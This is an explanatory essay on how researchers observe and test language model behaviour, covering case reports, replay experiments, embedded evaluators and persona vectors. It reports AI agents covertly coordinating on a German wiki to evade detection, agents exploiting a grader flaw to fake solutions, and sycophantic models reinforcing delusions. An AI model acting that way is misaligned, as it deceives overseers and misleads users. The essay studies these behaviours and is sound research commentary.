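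The investigators' agreed scope was also narrow. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents during training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that followed, or how well OpenAI had handled the case. The final reports by OpenAI and METR, published on 26 August, don't explicitly mention the German wiki, which outsiders found at about the same time by searching the public internet. A short visit on agreed terms is good for understanding a case the company has already identified, but finding unknown cases takes wider searches or evaluators with permanent access.

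Chains of thought may also mislead. They can leave out what influenced the model's action, and an agent that writes "I need to understand the scorer" may have picked up the phrase from another agent's message. Still, reasoning written before an action is better evidence of its cause than an explanation the agent gives afterwards when asked.

### How to write up a case

Doctors have long published reports on single patients with unusual symptoms. The CARE guidelines, published in 2013, list what such a report should contain, including a timeline, the tests that led to the diagnosis, the treatment and what happened later. M-CARE is a proposed format for similar standardised case reports on odd behaviour in AI models.

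A good report on an agent would include the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools, the memory and the full transcript. It would also cover how the observer found the case, how many other runs they looked at, whether they had contacted the agent, and whether the behaviour recurred when somebody repeated the run. Few reports on public incidents can include all of this.

| | German wiki | Link-scanner records | Tencent's agents | Inside OpenAI |
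| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main record | Posts and page visits | Public scans | Public scans, inboxes and replies | Transcripts and messages |
| Operator | Inferred, later acknowledged | Inferred for part of the activity | Inferred, later acknowledged | Known |
| Agents' reasoning | Not available | Not available | Not available | Available |
| Agents that did nothing unusual | Mostly invisible | Mostly invisible | Mostly invisible | Partly visible |
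| Contact with the agents | None reported | None reported | Yes | None reported |

A standard format would make such gaps easier to see, because the author would have to write "unknown" next to the model version instead of leaving it out. It would also help people compare cases. But it can't make a case representative, and a neat form may make a doubtful attribution look more reliable than it is. Medical terms are also risky, because calling an agent's behaviour a "disorder" assumes that the cause lies in the model, when it may lie in the task or the instructions.

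Without careful case reports, public incident registers can list one case several times with conflicting dates. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists the wiki case once, with a start date of 24 May 2026, and describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI". The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI-generated summaries and lists the same case at least three times. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the case with the Hugging Face attack, although the researchers believe that different groups of agents were responsible. Counting the entries by year would therefore produce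 separate takeovers of a German wiki in 2023, 2024 and 2026.

### The missing denominator

Even a perfect register would count only the cases that somebody found. If agents carry out N runs, a fraction r of them misbehave, and each case has a probability d of leaving a trace that somebody finds and reports, the expected number of known cases is

N × r × d.

Outsiders see only the number of cases that people find, which depends on the number of runs, the rate at which runs go wrong, and the share of those cases that people find. Suppose two companies each carry out a million runs, and one run in a thousand goes wrong at both, so that each has 1,000 cases. If the first company's agents write on public websites and people find 2 percent of their cases, the public will know of 20. If the second company's agents work on private servers and people find 0.1 percent, the public will know of one.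 The first company will look twenty times as bad although its agents behave the same. Estimating the rate at which runs go wrong requires a sample of ordinary runs, like the samples of conversations that companies draw from their logs.

The probability d also differs between kinds of behaviour. Agents that organise a secret message board make a good story, so journalists report on them and volunteers search for more cases. An agent that invents a statistic in a spreadsheet may do more harm, but few people will notice or report it. A rise in reports can also come from more searching. Nearly all the wiki and scanner activity took place before September 2026, but most of the public reports on it appeared that month.

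In a laboratory study that Clark describes, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems and a shared message board, and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Because DeepMind could see every agent, it could also count those that didn't cheat. Nine percent used the flaw and another 5 percent did so after hesitating, while 24 percent refused and reported it or protested. The other 62 percent never learned of it.

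Someone who saw only the 34 false solutions might have concluded that the whole group was cheating. Researchers who read the German wiki could make a similar mistake, because an agent that found the board and decided not to use it would have left no post. However, DeepMind's percentages come from a single run.

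## Close observation by individual researchers, and the trade-off between access and bias

One person with a chat window can also study a model, without server logs or an invitation from a company. Some people have talked with language models for hours at a time over several years, and they noticed some behaviours before anyone had measured them. But they choose what to ask, how to interpret the answers and which conversations to publish, which can bias their findings.

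### What bandwidth means

Feuillade-Montixi and Kees describe field work as a trade-off between personal bias and bandwidth, their term for the flow of information between researcher and subject. In their account, an experimenter restricts bandwidth to control other factors, while a field worker gets more bandwidth but introduces personal bias. They think discoveries like Goodall's justify accepting this bias, and add that strict control can even make findings less reliable.

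The difference in bandwidth is large when measured in bits. A multiple-choice answer with four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a test of 500 questions yields at most 1,000 bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a conversation in which the model writes 10,000 words contains roughly 50,000 bits.

However, much of that information may be about the researcher. The information that a reply Y gives about the model M is

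I(M; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | M),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reply and H(Y | M) is the uncertainty that remains once we know which model wrote it. Suppose a researcher is talking to one of two models, each equally likely, and asks whether it has feelings. If one model says yes to a neutral question 40 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, the answer is worth about 0.14 bits. If a leading question gets a yes from both models 95 percent of the time, the yes tells the researcher nothing about which model it is.

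The trade-off is also weaker for models than for animals. Goodall had to get close to the chimpanzees to see much, because they ran away at first. Someone reading a stored transcript can see every word without having influenced the conversation, although their expectations still affect what they notice. The trade-off applies mainly to people who study a model through their own chats, since they usually have to write more prompts to get more text.

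Keeping a distance doesn't guarantee accuracy either. According to Asterisk, the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT might misunderstand "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence and ChatGPT understood it correctly, so a few minutes of testing would have prevented the mistake.

### Goodall's bananas and Clever Hans

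Goodall gave the chimpanzees at Gombe names, such as David Greybeard and Flo. Western naturalists at the time considered this bad practice because they worried about getting too close to the animals. But names helped her follow individuals for years and describe their families and friendships. Numbers would have served the same purpose, so the real risk was in how she interpreted the animals' behavior.

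Goodall's feeding station was a more serious problem because it changed the chimpanzees' behavior. After the chimpanzee David Greybeard took some bananas from her camp, she began to put them out regularly. This let her team watch the chimpanzees at close range. But while fruit in the forest is spread over a wide area, the bananas drew many chimpanzees and baboons to one spot, where they fought over the food. The team later cut back the feeding.

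In the 1970s, males from one Gombe community killed the males of a neighbouring one. Critics, including the anthropologist Margaret Power, argued that the years of feeding the chimpanzees bananas had caused such violence. Further observation at Gombe couldn't settle the question, because nobody could observe how the same chimpanzees would have behaved without the feeding. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues compared 18 chimpanzee communities and found that human interference, including feeding, did not explain how often chimpanzees killed one another. Feeding is therefore unlikely to be the general cause of lethal violence, though it may have affected events at Gombe.

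Clever Hans's observers misread behaviour that they were causing. A commission of experts watched the horse in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it, and nearly always wrong otherwise. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly when they expected Hans to start tapping, and moved their heads up slightly when he reached the right number. Pfungst kept making these movements involuntarily even after he knew about them.

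A user who responds enthusiastically to a model's mystical answers will probably get more of them, much as Jane Goodall's bananas drew more chimpanzees to her camp. If the user then concludes that the model is naturally mystical, they repeat the mistake of people who thought the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic, when he was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues.

### janus and the early discoveries

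One of the best-known observers of language models is janus, which Asterisk describes as the shared pen name of a husband and wife. In 2022 janus reported that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, kept giving nearly the same answer to requests with many good answers, such as picking a random number. An older version of GPT-3 varied its answers much more.

janus called this "mode collapse" and blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a model using people's judgments of its replies. Later researchers did find that this kind of training can reduce variety. But janus had to correct the original explanation after learning that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 in that way. The observation was right, and the suggested cause was wrong for the model in which janus had seen it. From outside the company, janus could compare the two models' outputs but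 not their training.

In another 2022 essay, *Simulators*, janus argued that a language model is better understood as a simulator of many characters than as a single character. This claim is harder to test because it is partly a way of describing models. Some later evidence fits it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites work by Lu and colleagues in which some conversations, including those with emotionally vulnerable users, moved a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with its usual assistant character.

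Amateurs also helped discover that models solve problems better when they write out their reasoning. According to Asterisk, both academics and people playing with early versions of GPT found forms of this technique. GPT-3 often failed at mathematical word problems, but did better when the user added "Let's think step by step". Researchers could easily confirm this because the problems had correct answers, but they have no answer key for claims about what a model is really like.

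### Larissa Schiavo's naturalism

In her 2026 essay on "LLM naturalism", Larissa Schiavo argues for the method and doesn't claim a particular discovery. In the passages Carrigan quotes, she recommends it to researchers working on alignment or AI welfare. She says that naturalists' observations have already led to more careful work over the past two years. Researchers at first treated models' self-reports with caution and proposed ways to check them, then later added welfare interviews and studies of models' internal circuits.

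This history is plausible, but the order of events doesn't show that naturalists' observations caused the later studies. Schiavo also argues that evaluation awareness makes observation more important. That is a good reason to watch models in ordinary use, but a weaker reason to trust a researcher's own probing chats, because a model may recognise those as tests too.

### Adele Lopez and the "spiral" personas

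For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing in conversations with people who had apparently become psychotic. She did all the work by hand, in case an AI assistant would sabotage it.

Lopez found a pattern that she thought extended well beyond psychosis. Typically, a user reported having "awakened" a character in ChatGPT, then began posting its long statements about consciousness, spirals and recursion. The user and the character often published "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Lopez calls a character parasitic if it harms the user, and believes most do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. She credits a Reddit user with documenting the pattern before she did.

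She also writes that the vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o. But by a figure she uses elsewhere in the post, GPT-4o answered 65 percent of ChatGPT queries, so most of the cases would have begun with it even if every model behaved the same way.

Better evidence comes from SpiralBench, a test in which one model plays a user and talks to another for 20 turns. Its 30 opening prompts cover subjects such as mania, conspiracies and spirals. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on this test and disagreed with the simulated user more. This matched what people were saying on social media. But the prompts introduce the odd subjects themselves, so SpiralBench doesn't test Lopez's further claim that GPT-4o produced such characters unprompted.

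Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sudden rise at the start of April. If these dates are right, the sycophantic GPT-4o update of late April can't have started the rise, although that is a popular explanation. She suspects an earlier update, on 27 March, but this is only a guess from the timing. The rise could also have come from the many new users attracted by the image generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 25 March, or from seed prompts spreading from person to person without any change to the model. Lopez could see only the people who posted, so she couldn't compare weekly rates per thousand users, as OpenAI could.

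She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of character. This supports her claim that the prompts work. A better test would also have used equally mystical prompts that weren't seeds and had someone else judge the replies without knowing which prompt produced them.

Lopez is least convincing about what the characters want. She suggests that if they are acting as agents, their shared themes are among the clearest signs of what AI systems actually want. She thinks the themes mostly arose independently, citing users who were upset to find other people publishing ideas they had thought were their own. But those users had often talked to the same model, so similar replies don't require a shared goal. Many of them also read the same forums, and Lopez admits she doesn't know whether the characters' frequent use of the word "ache" arose separately or spread by copying.

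A commenter on Lopez's post complained that she had analysed the texts closely but said little about what the users believed. People who think a conscious being needs their help have an obvious reason to post on its behalf, and the commenter considered this misguided altruism, not parasitism. Lopez replied that she hadn't wanted to expose or diagnose strangers, and that a willing host can still have a parasite. Interviews would have helped establish what the users believed. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, calls her use of the parasite idea mostly descriptive so far and discusses what the idea predicts.

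### How observers influence what they find

Suppose a user believes a chatbot has a hidden self. They ask what it would say without its rules, and it answers with a hint of longing, which fits the question. They write back that they always sensed someone was there. Both messages are part of the context, so the next reply will probably continue the theme. After thirty turns, the character has a name and a past, and the user reports having discovered it. If the chatbot has a memory feature, the next conversation may start with notes about the character.

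A user may ask leading questions without noticing. janus told Asterisk that if you have a story about what the model is, "everything you say will contain that influence". This applies to sceptics too, since someone who expects dull answers and asks only dull questions will probably get dull answers.

A chat window also makes it easy to try again. If a striking reply comes up 5 percent of the time, someone who generates 50 replies has a 92 percent chance of seeing it at least once:

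1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If researchers publish only one of a model's replies, readers can't tell whether it is the model's usual answer. Popular accounts of animals have a similar problem because, as Asterisk points out, few people would share a video of a salmon failing to recognise itself in a mirror.

Fluent writing makes these mistakes easier to make. People attributed intentions to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychoanalyst with simple rules, and current models write far better. When a model writes that it is afraid, it uses the words a frightened person would use, because it learned from people's writing. Those words alone can't show whether anything in the model resembles fear.

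Published observations can affect later models, since developers train them on text from the internet. Lopez found that many of the characters' manifestos were explicitly meant to get into future training data. If a later model starts to write about spirals, it may be repeating text about GPT-4o from its training data, so researchers shouldn't automatically count it as a separate case. Lopez recommends that developers leave this material out of training. Observers can at least record when a model's training data ends and what people had published by then.

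### Ways to check an observer

The easiest defence against bias is to publish the whole transcript, along with the attempts that produced nothing interesting. Readers can then see who first raised a subject, as they could in Roose's conversation about the "shadow self".

Observers should also list the behaviours they are looking for before they start to count. An entry such as "claims to suffer" needs a rule about whether a line spoken by a character in a story qualifies. Observers can build the list from early conversations, but the count should come from new ones. Otherwise, they could define a behaviour to fit the examples that seemed striking.

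Next, at least two people should code the transcripts separately, without knowing which model wrote them or what the observer hoped to find. Suppose two coders read 100 replies and decide whether each one claims to have feelings:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: yes | 15 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 70 |

They agree on 85 replies. But the first coder says yes 25 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, so by luck alone they would agree on

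0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65

of them. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57, which many researchers would call moderate agreement.

Kappa is especially useful for rare behaviour. If two coders read 100 replies and both say yes to one, each says yes to two that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 95, they agree 96 percent of the time, but kappa is only about 0.31. Most of their agreement is on replies where neither saw the behaviour. A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, because two people with the same bias will agree.

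Coding can't correct for leading questions either, because the observer has already influenced the replies. For that, people with opposite expectations need to hold the conversations. Suppose a believer and a sceptic each have 20 conversations with two models, and blind coders count how many contain a claim to have feelings:

| | Believer | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
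| Model B | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Here the results vary greatly with the observer but hardly at all with the model. If the believer had reported only their conversations with model A, readers might have attributed the observer's effect to the model.

Another option is to have a model play the user. In *CoMPASS*, one model tries to form an emotional bond with another. The researchers combined 4 user personalities, 5 patterns of escalation and 8 models, and ran each combination 5 times, for 800 transcripts. This puts similar pressure on each model and keeps an observer's changing mood from affecting the results. But the simulated user deliberately steers the conversation toward a bond, so the results show how models respond to that pressure, not what they do unprompted.

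Competing companies can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 using simulated scenarios. Each temporarily gave the other access with looser safety filters. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse more often than its o3 model did. Claude models were more cautious, but they were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions. Competitors have a reason to look for each other's faults, which makes these tests more credible than self-assessment, but they may still share an interest in avoiding results that would damage the whole industry.

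### Who can see what

Individual researchers can reword a leading prompt, but they can't give themselves more access to a model. People outside the developer generally see less of a model's behaviour, and those with more access often have a stake in what they find.

| Access | What it adds | What the researcher still can't see | Possible interest in the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own chats | Long, close contact with the product | Hidden instructions, other users | Attention, or attachment to a theory or a character |
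| API | Control of the context and many repeats | The product around the model | Dependence on the developer's terms |
| Donated logs | Other people's histories over months | People who didn't donate | Donors may want others to recognise a harm |
| Embedded investigators | Internal records, unreleased models and staff | Whatever their agreement leaves out | Need for the company's continued goodwill |
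| Developer's full records | Nearly everything the model wrote | What users do away from the screen | Sales, reputation and legal risk |

A conflict of interest doesn't make a finding false. Anthropic's report that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common is easier to believe because it reflected badly on the company's own product. A reassuring result from a developer deserves more suspicion, particularly if nobody else can check the records. The stakes can be high. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

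Outside evaluators also depend on developers. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still has another because a company can decline to invite it again. For a review of a 2025 risk report, Anthropic gave METR unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Readers can't check this material, but METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on it.

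NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, because evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest.

### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI soon published its expectations for evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI listed four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

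Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

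Accenture is an odd choice for an independent observer because it has significant business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff may still do careful work, but a favourable report from them would be weaker evidence than the same report from an organisation that doesn't sell services built on Claude.

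At OpenAI, a dispute arose before the plan began. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make them poor informants for an investigator.

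On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ a lot in length and subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed | Freedom to set priorities within that run |
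| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The terms for Apollo are the most detailed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says that its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

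These rights let readers know that something is missing and roughly why, but they can't make up for evidence that Apollo never sees. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may talk to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for the company and the public, but Mother Jones reports that Transluce is limited to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

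Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may well find important faults in the models, but they are mainly helping OpenAI's own staff, so their work is a poor substitute for an independent audit.

Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the German wiki, criticises the arrangement in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees can point out what an investigator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and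 that they can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't fulfil the promise of employee-like access. That's correct on the terms published as of late November 2026, because an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to each colleague. The assessors have far more access than a person with a chat window, including to unreleased models and records from training. But OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on training and internal use, and none of the four is a study of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

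## From a field observation to an experiment or a mechanism

When a model does something odd in an ordinary conversation, a researcher who has a copy of the context and the same version of the model can often rerun the conversation from just before the odd reply, as many times as they like. This works because the model's weights don't change during the conversation, and whatever it has picked up along the way is in its context. Zoologists can't do the same with a chimpanzee that has fought over bananas, because it remembers the fight. Nobody could rerun the early years at Gombe without Goodall's feeding station.

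A full investigation would go in this order:

1. Save the whole context and note the exact version of the model.
2. Replay the context unchanged, many times, to see how often the behaviour recurs.
3. Change one element and replay it again.
4. Repeat the comparison on conversations that played no part in finding the effect.
5. Look for something inside the model that differs when the behaviour occurs.
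6. Change that internal feature and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

The last two steps require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can generally take them only with open-weight models.

### What a replay needs

Users often can't replay a conversation from the messages they see, because they usually have no copy of the system prompt, memory notes and web pages that the model also received. An outsider can paste the visible conversation into the API, but Wang and colleagues found that the API doesn't reliably match the chat website, even with a copied system prompt. Companies also withdraw old models, and if nobody outside has a copy of the weights, outsiders can no longer check observations about those models.

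Agent sessions are even harder to replay, because a transcript records only what the tools returned for the commands the agent actually gave. If the replayed agent opens a different file, the researcher needs a snapshot of the machine as it was during the original session, or a simulation of the tools like the one OpenAI built for its coding sessions. A snapshot cannot reproduce the responses of people outside the machine, such as a stranger who answered the agent's email.

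Researchers who run the model on their own machines can avoid most of these problems. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers write a fixed transcript, including any of the model's own turns, run the model on it and save the model's internal state at the end. They restore that state before each question, so earlier questions and answers can't affect later ones. They also checked, on two families of models, that repeated restorations gave reproducible results.

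These researchers don't sample replies at all. They take a list of candidate replies and compute how likely the model is to produce each one. For a reply made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability is

P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

This removes the sampling error that comes from drawing a limited number of replies. However, it covers only the wordings the researchers thought of, and a model can agree with a mistake in many ways.

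Whichever method researchers use, they need to replay the original input unchanged to get a baseline for how often the reply occurs. They noticed the reply because it was unusual, so it may be rare. Suppose the model gives it once in a hundred draws. Even after an edit that has no effect, the next reply will probably be normal, and the edit will seem to have fixed the problem.

### A worked example

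In an invented case, a user chats with a model at length about their garden, and both are warm and complimentary. The user then writes that 17, 26 and 38 pots add up to 71 and asks whether to order that many. The correct total is 81, but the model replies that 71 looks right.

A researcher replays the saved context 50 times, and the model endorses the wrong sum in 20 of them. The researcher then deletes the friendly turns, leaves the question about the pots and runs another 50 replays. This time the model endorses the wrong sum in 5. The difference is

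20/50 − 5/50 = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

Its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.081,

which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.081, or about 0.14 to 0.46. The deletion therefore very probably made a difference, but the researcher can't say whether the difference is closer to 15 percentage points or 45.

The researcher also can't yet say that friendliness was the cause, because deleting the turns made the conversation shorter. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports a real experiment that also changed content and length together. In each of 30 software engineering scenarios, the model got the same final question with and without earlier discussions of other approaches. The context averaged 31 messages with those discussions and 13 without them. This is a sensible way to test whether programmers should branch off side discussions, since doing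 so changes both content and length, but it doesn't separate the effect of irrelevant content from the effect of length.

Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis faces a severe test if it would almost certainly fail were it false. Deleting the friendly turns isn't a severe test of the friendliness hypothesis, because the rate could also fall if length were the real cause. A better test replaces the friendly turns with neutral ones of the same length, say a dry exchange about train timetables:

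| Version of the conversation | If friendliness is the cause | If length is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly turns kept | About 20 of 50 | About 20 of 50 |
| Friendly turns deleted | About 5 of 50 | About 5 of 50 |
| Neutral turns of equal length | About 5 of 50 | About 20 of 50 |

The researcher should also try the conversation with the correct sum, because a model that has stopped checking the arithmetic and accepts any answer has a different problem from one that gets sums wrong.

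### Fresh replays and fresh conversations

Suppose that deleting the friendly turns was the twentieth edit the researcher tried, after changing the user's name, the kind of plant, the punctuation and so on. If none of twenty edits has any effect and the researcher tests each one separately at the usual 5 percent level, the chance that at least one will look significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The best-looking edit will also tend to look better than it is, because the researcher picked it for its low measured rate. If the model's true rate stays at 40 percent under all twenty edits, the lowest of the twenty measured rates will still average about 27 percent.

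A drop from 20 to 5 is too large to dismiss in this way. It would occur by chance in about one comparison in a thousand, so it would be surprising even among twenty comparisons. But 0.30 may still overstate the effect. A researcher can correct for this with little extra work by settling on one edit, running new replays of both versions, and reporting only the new results.

More replays of the same garden chat can't show whether the finding applies to anyone else. To learn about friendly chats in general, the researcher would collect, say, 40 of them from different people, replay each in both versions and calculate the difference dᵢ for each chat. The average difference has a standard error of s_d/√40, where s_d is the standard deviation of those differences. Comparing each chat with its own altered version removes the variation caused by some users being more persuasive than others.

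*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of conversations about mental health, applies this paired design to 518 conversations. In each, the researchers found the first chatbot message that scored at least 7 for concern and had at least one more exchange after it. They kept everything before that message the same, along with the system prompts and the choice of model. Another model then rewrote one message to put less pressure on the chatbot while still sounding like the same person. The researchers then generated one branch with the original message and one with the rewritten message.

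To find out whether the effect of the rewritten message lasts, they fit a linear model to the later turns:

score = a + b × branch + c × turn + d × (branch × turn),

where "branch" is 0 for the original and 1 for the altered version. The coefficient b measures the gap between the branches at the start, and d measures how it changes with each turn. If b is negative and d is positive, the calmer message helps at first but the benefit fades.

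Because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong, they can learn what helps once trouble has started, but not how often it starts or whether a calmer message matters in conversations that were going well. They also had to leave out Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that most rarely reached the threshold, because it had produced only two eligible conversations.

### Finding and testing odd behaviour automatically

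A person can run a few such investigations a week. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated the work with a system called CHIVE (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). It draws tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, and has a model answer each one 30 times. A second model reads the answers and flags an unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. A separate judge reviews whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

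In one case, a user asked for an explanation of a short animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

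This edit isolates the effect of the names unusually well, because they don't change what the function does. The mistake came back when the agent tried "upper" and "lower", but not when it tried "multiplier" and "offset". Gemma was evidently relying on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user's prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

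A complete investigation costs about 1 to 2 dollars when an expensive model runs it, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on the agents' written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also filter out behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording.

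Karvonen and colleagues describe the behaviours as occurring "in the wild", which is truer of the prompts than of the replies. The WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT and never received Gemma's answer about the animation script. The method finds mistakes that a model makes on realistic questions, which is much better than inventing the questions. To investigate something a deployed product said, researchers would still need that product's full context.

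### From changes of character to directions inside the model

Editing the prompt can show which words matter, but not what they change inside the model. Researchers have made the most progress on finding those internal changes by studying shifts in a chatbot's character. People had seen such shifts in deployed chatbots for years, including Sydney's declarations of love, GPT-4o's flattery, and the "spiral" characters that Lopez collected.

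In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a way to measure and change a character trait inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. From a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, an automatic procedure produces one set of replies that show the trait and another set that don't. It records the model's activations for both sets and subtracts one average from the other:

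v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activations point along v. They can also strengthen the trait by steering the model along v, or suppress it by steering in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

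Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the idea from single traits to the model's usual character as a whole. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive mind. For each role they used 5 system prompts and 240 questions, which made 1,200 replies. They discarded replies that didn't play the part and averaged the activations of the rest.

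Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical or romantic characters were at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants were at the other, close to the model's default character. They define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

Steering confirmed that the direction affects what a model writes. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the direction, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, models tended to write in a theatrical, mystical style.

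To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing stayed close to the assistant end. Conversations moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened with all three models and with each of the three models playing the user, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one simulated user.

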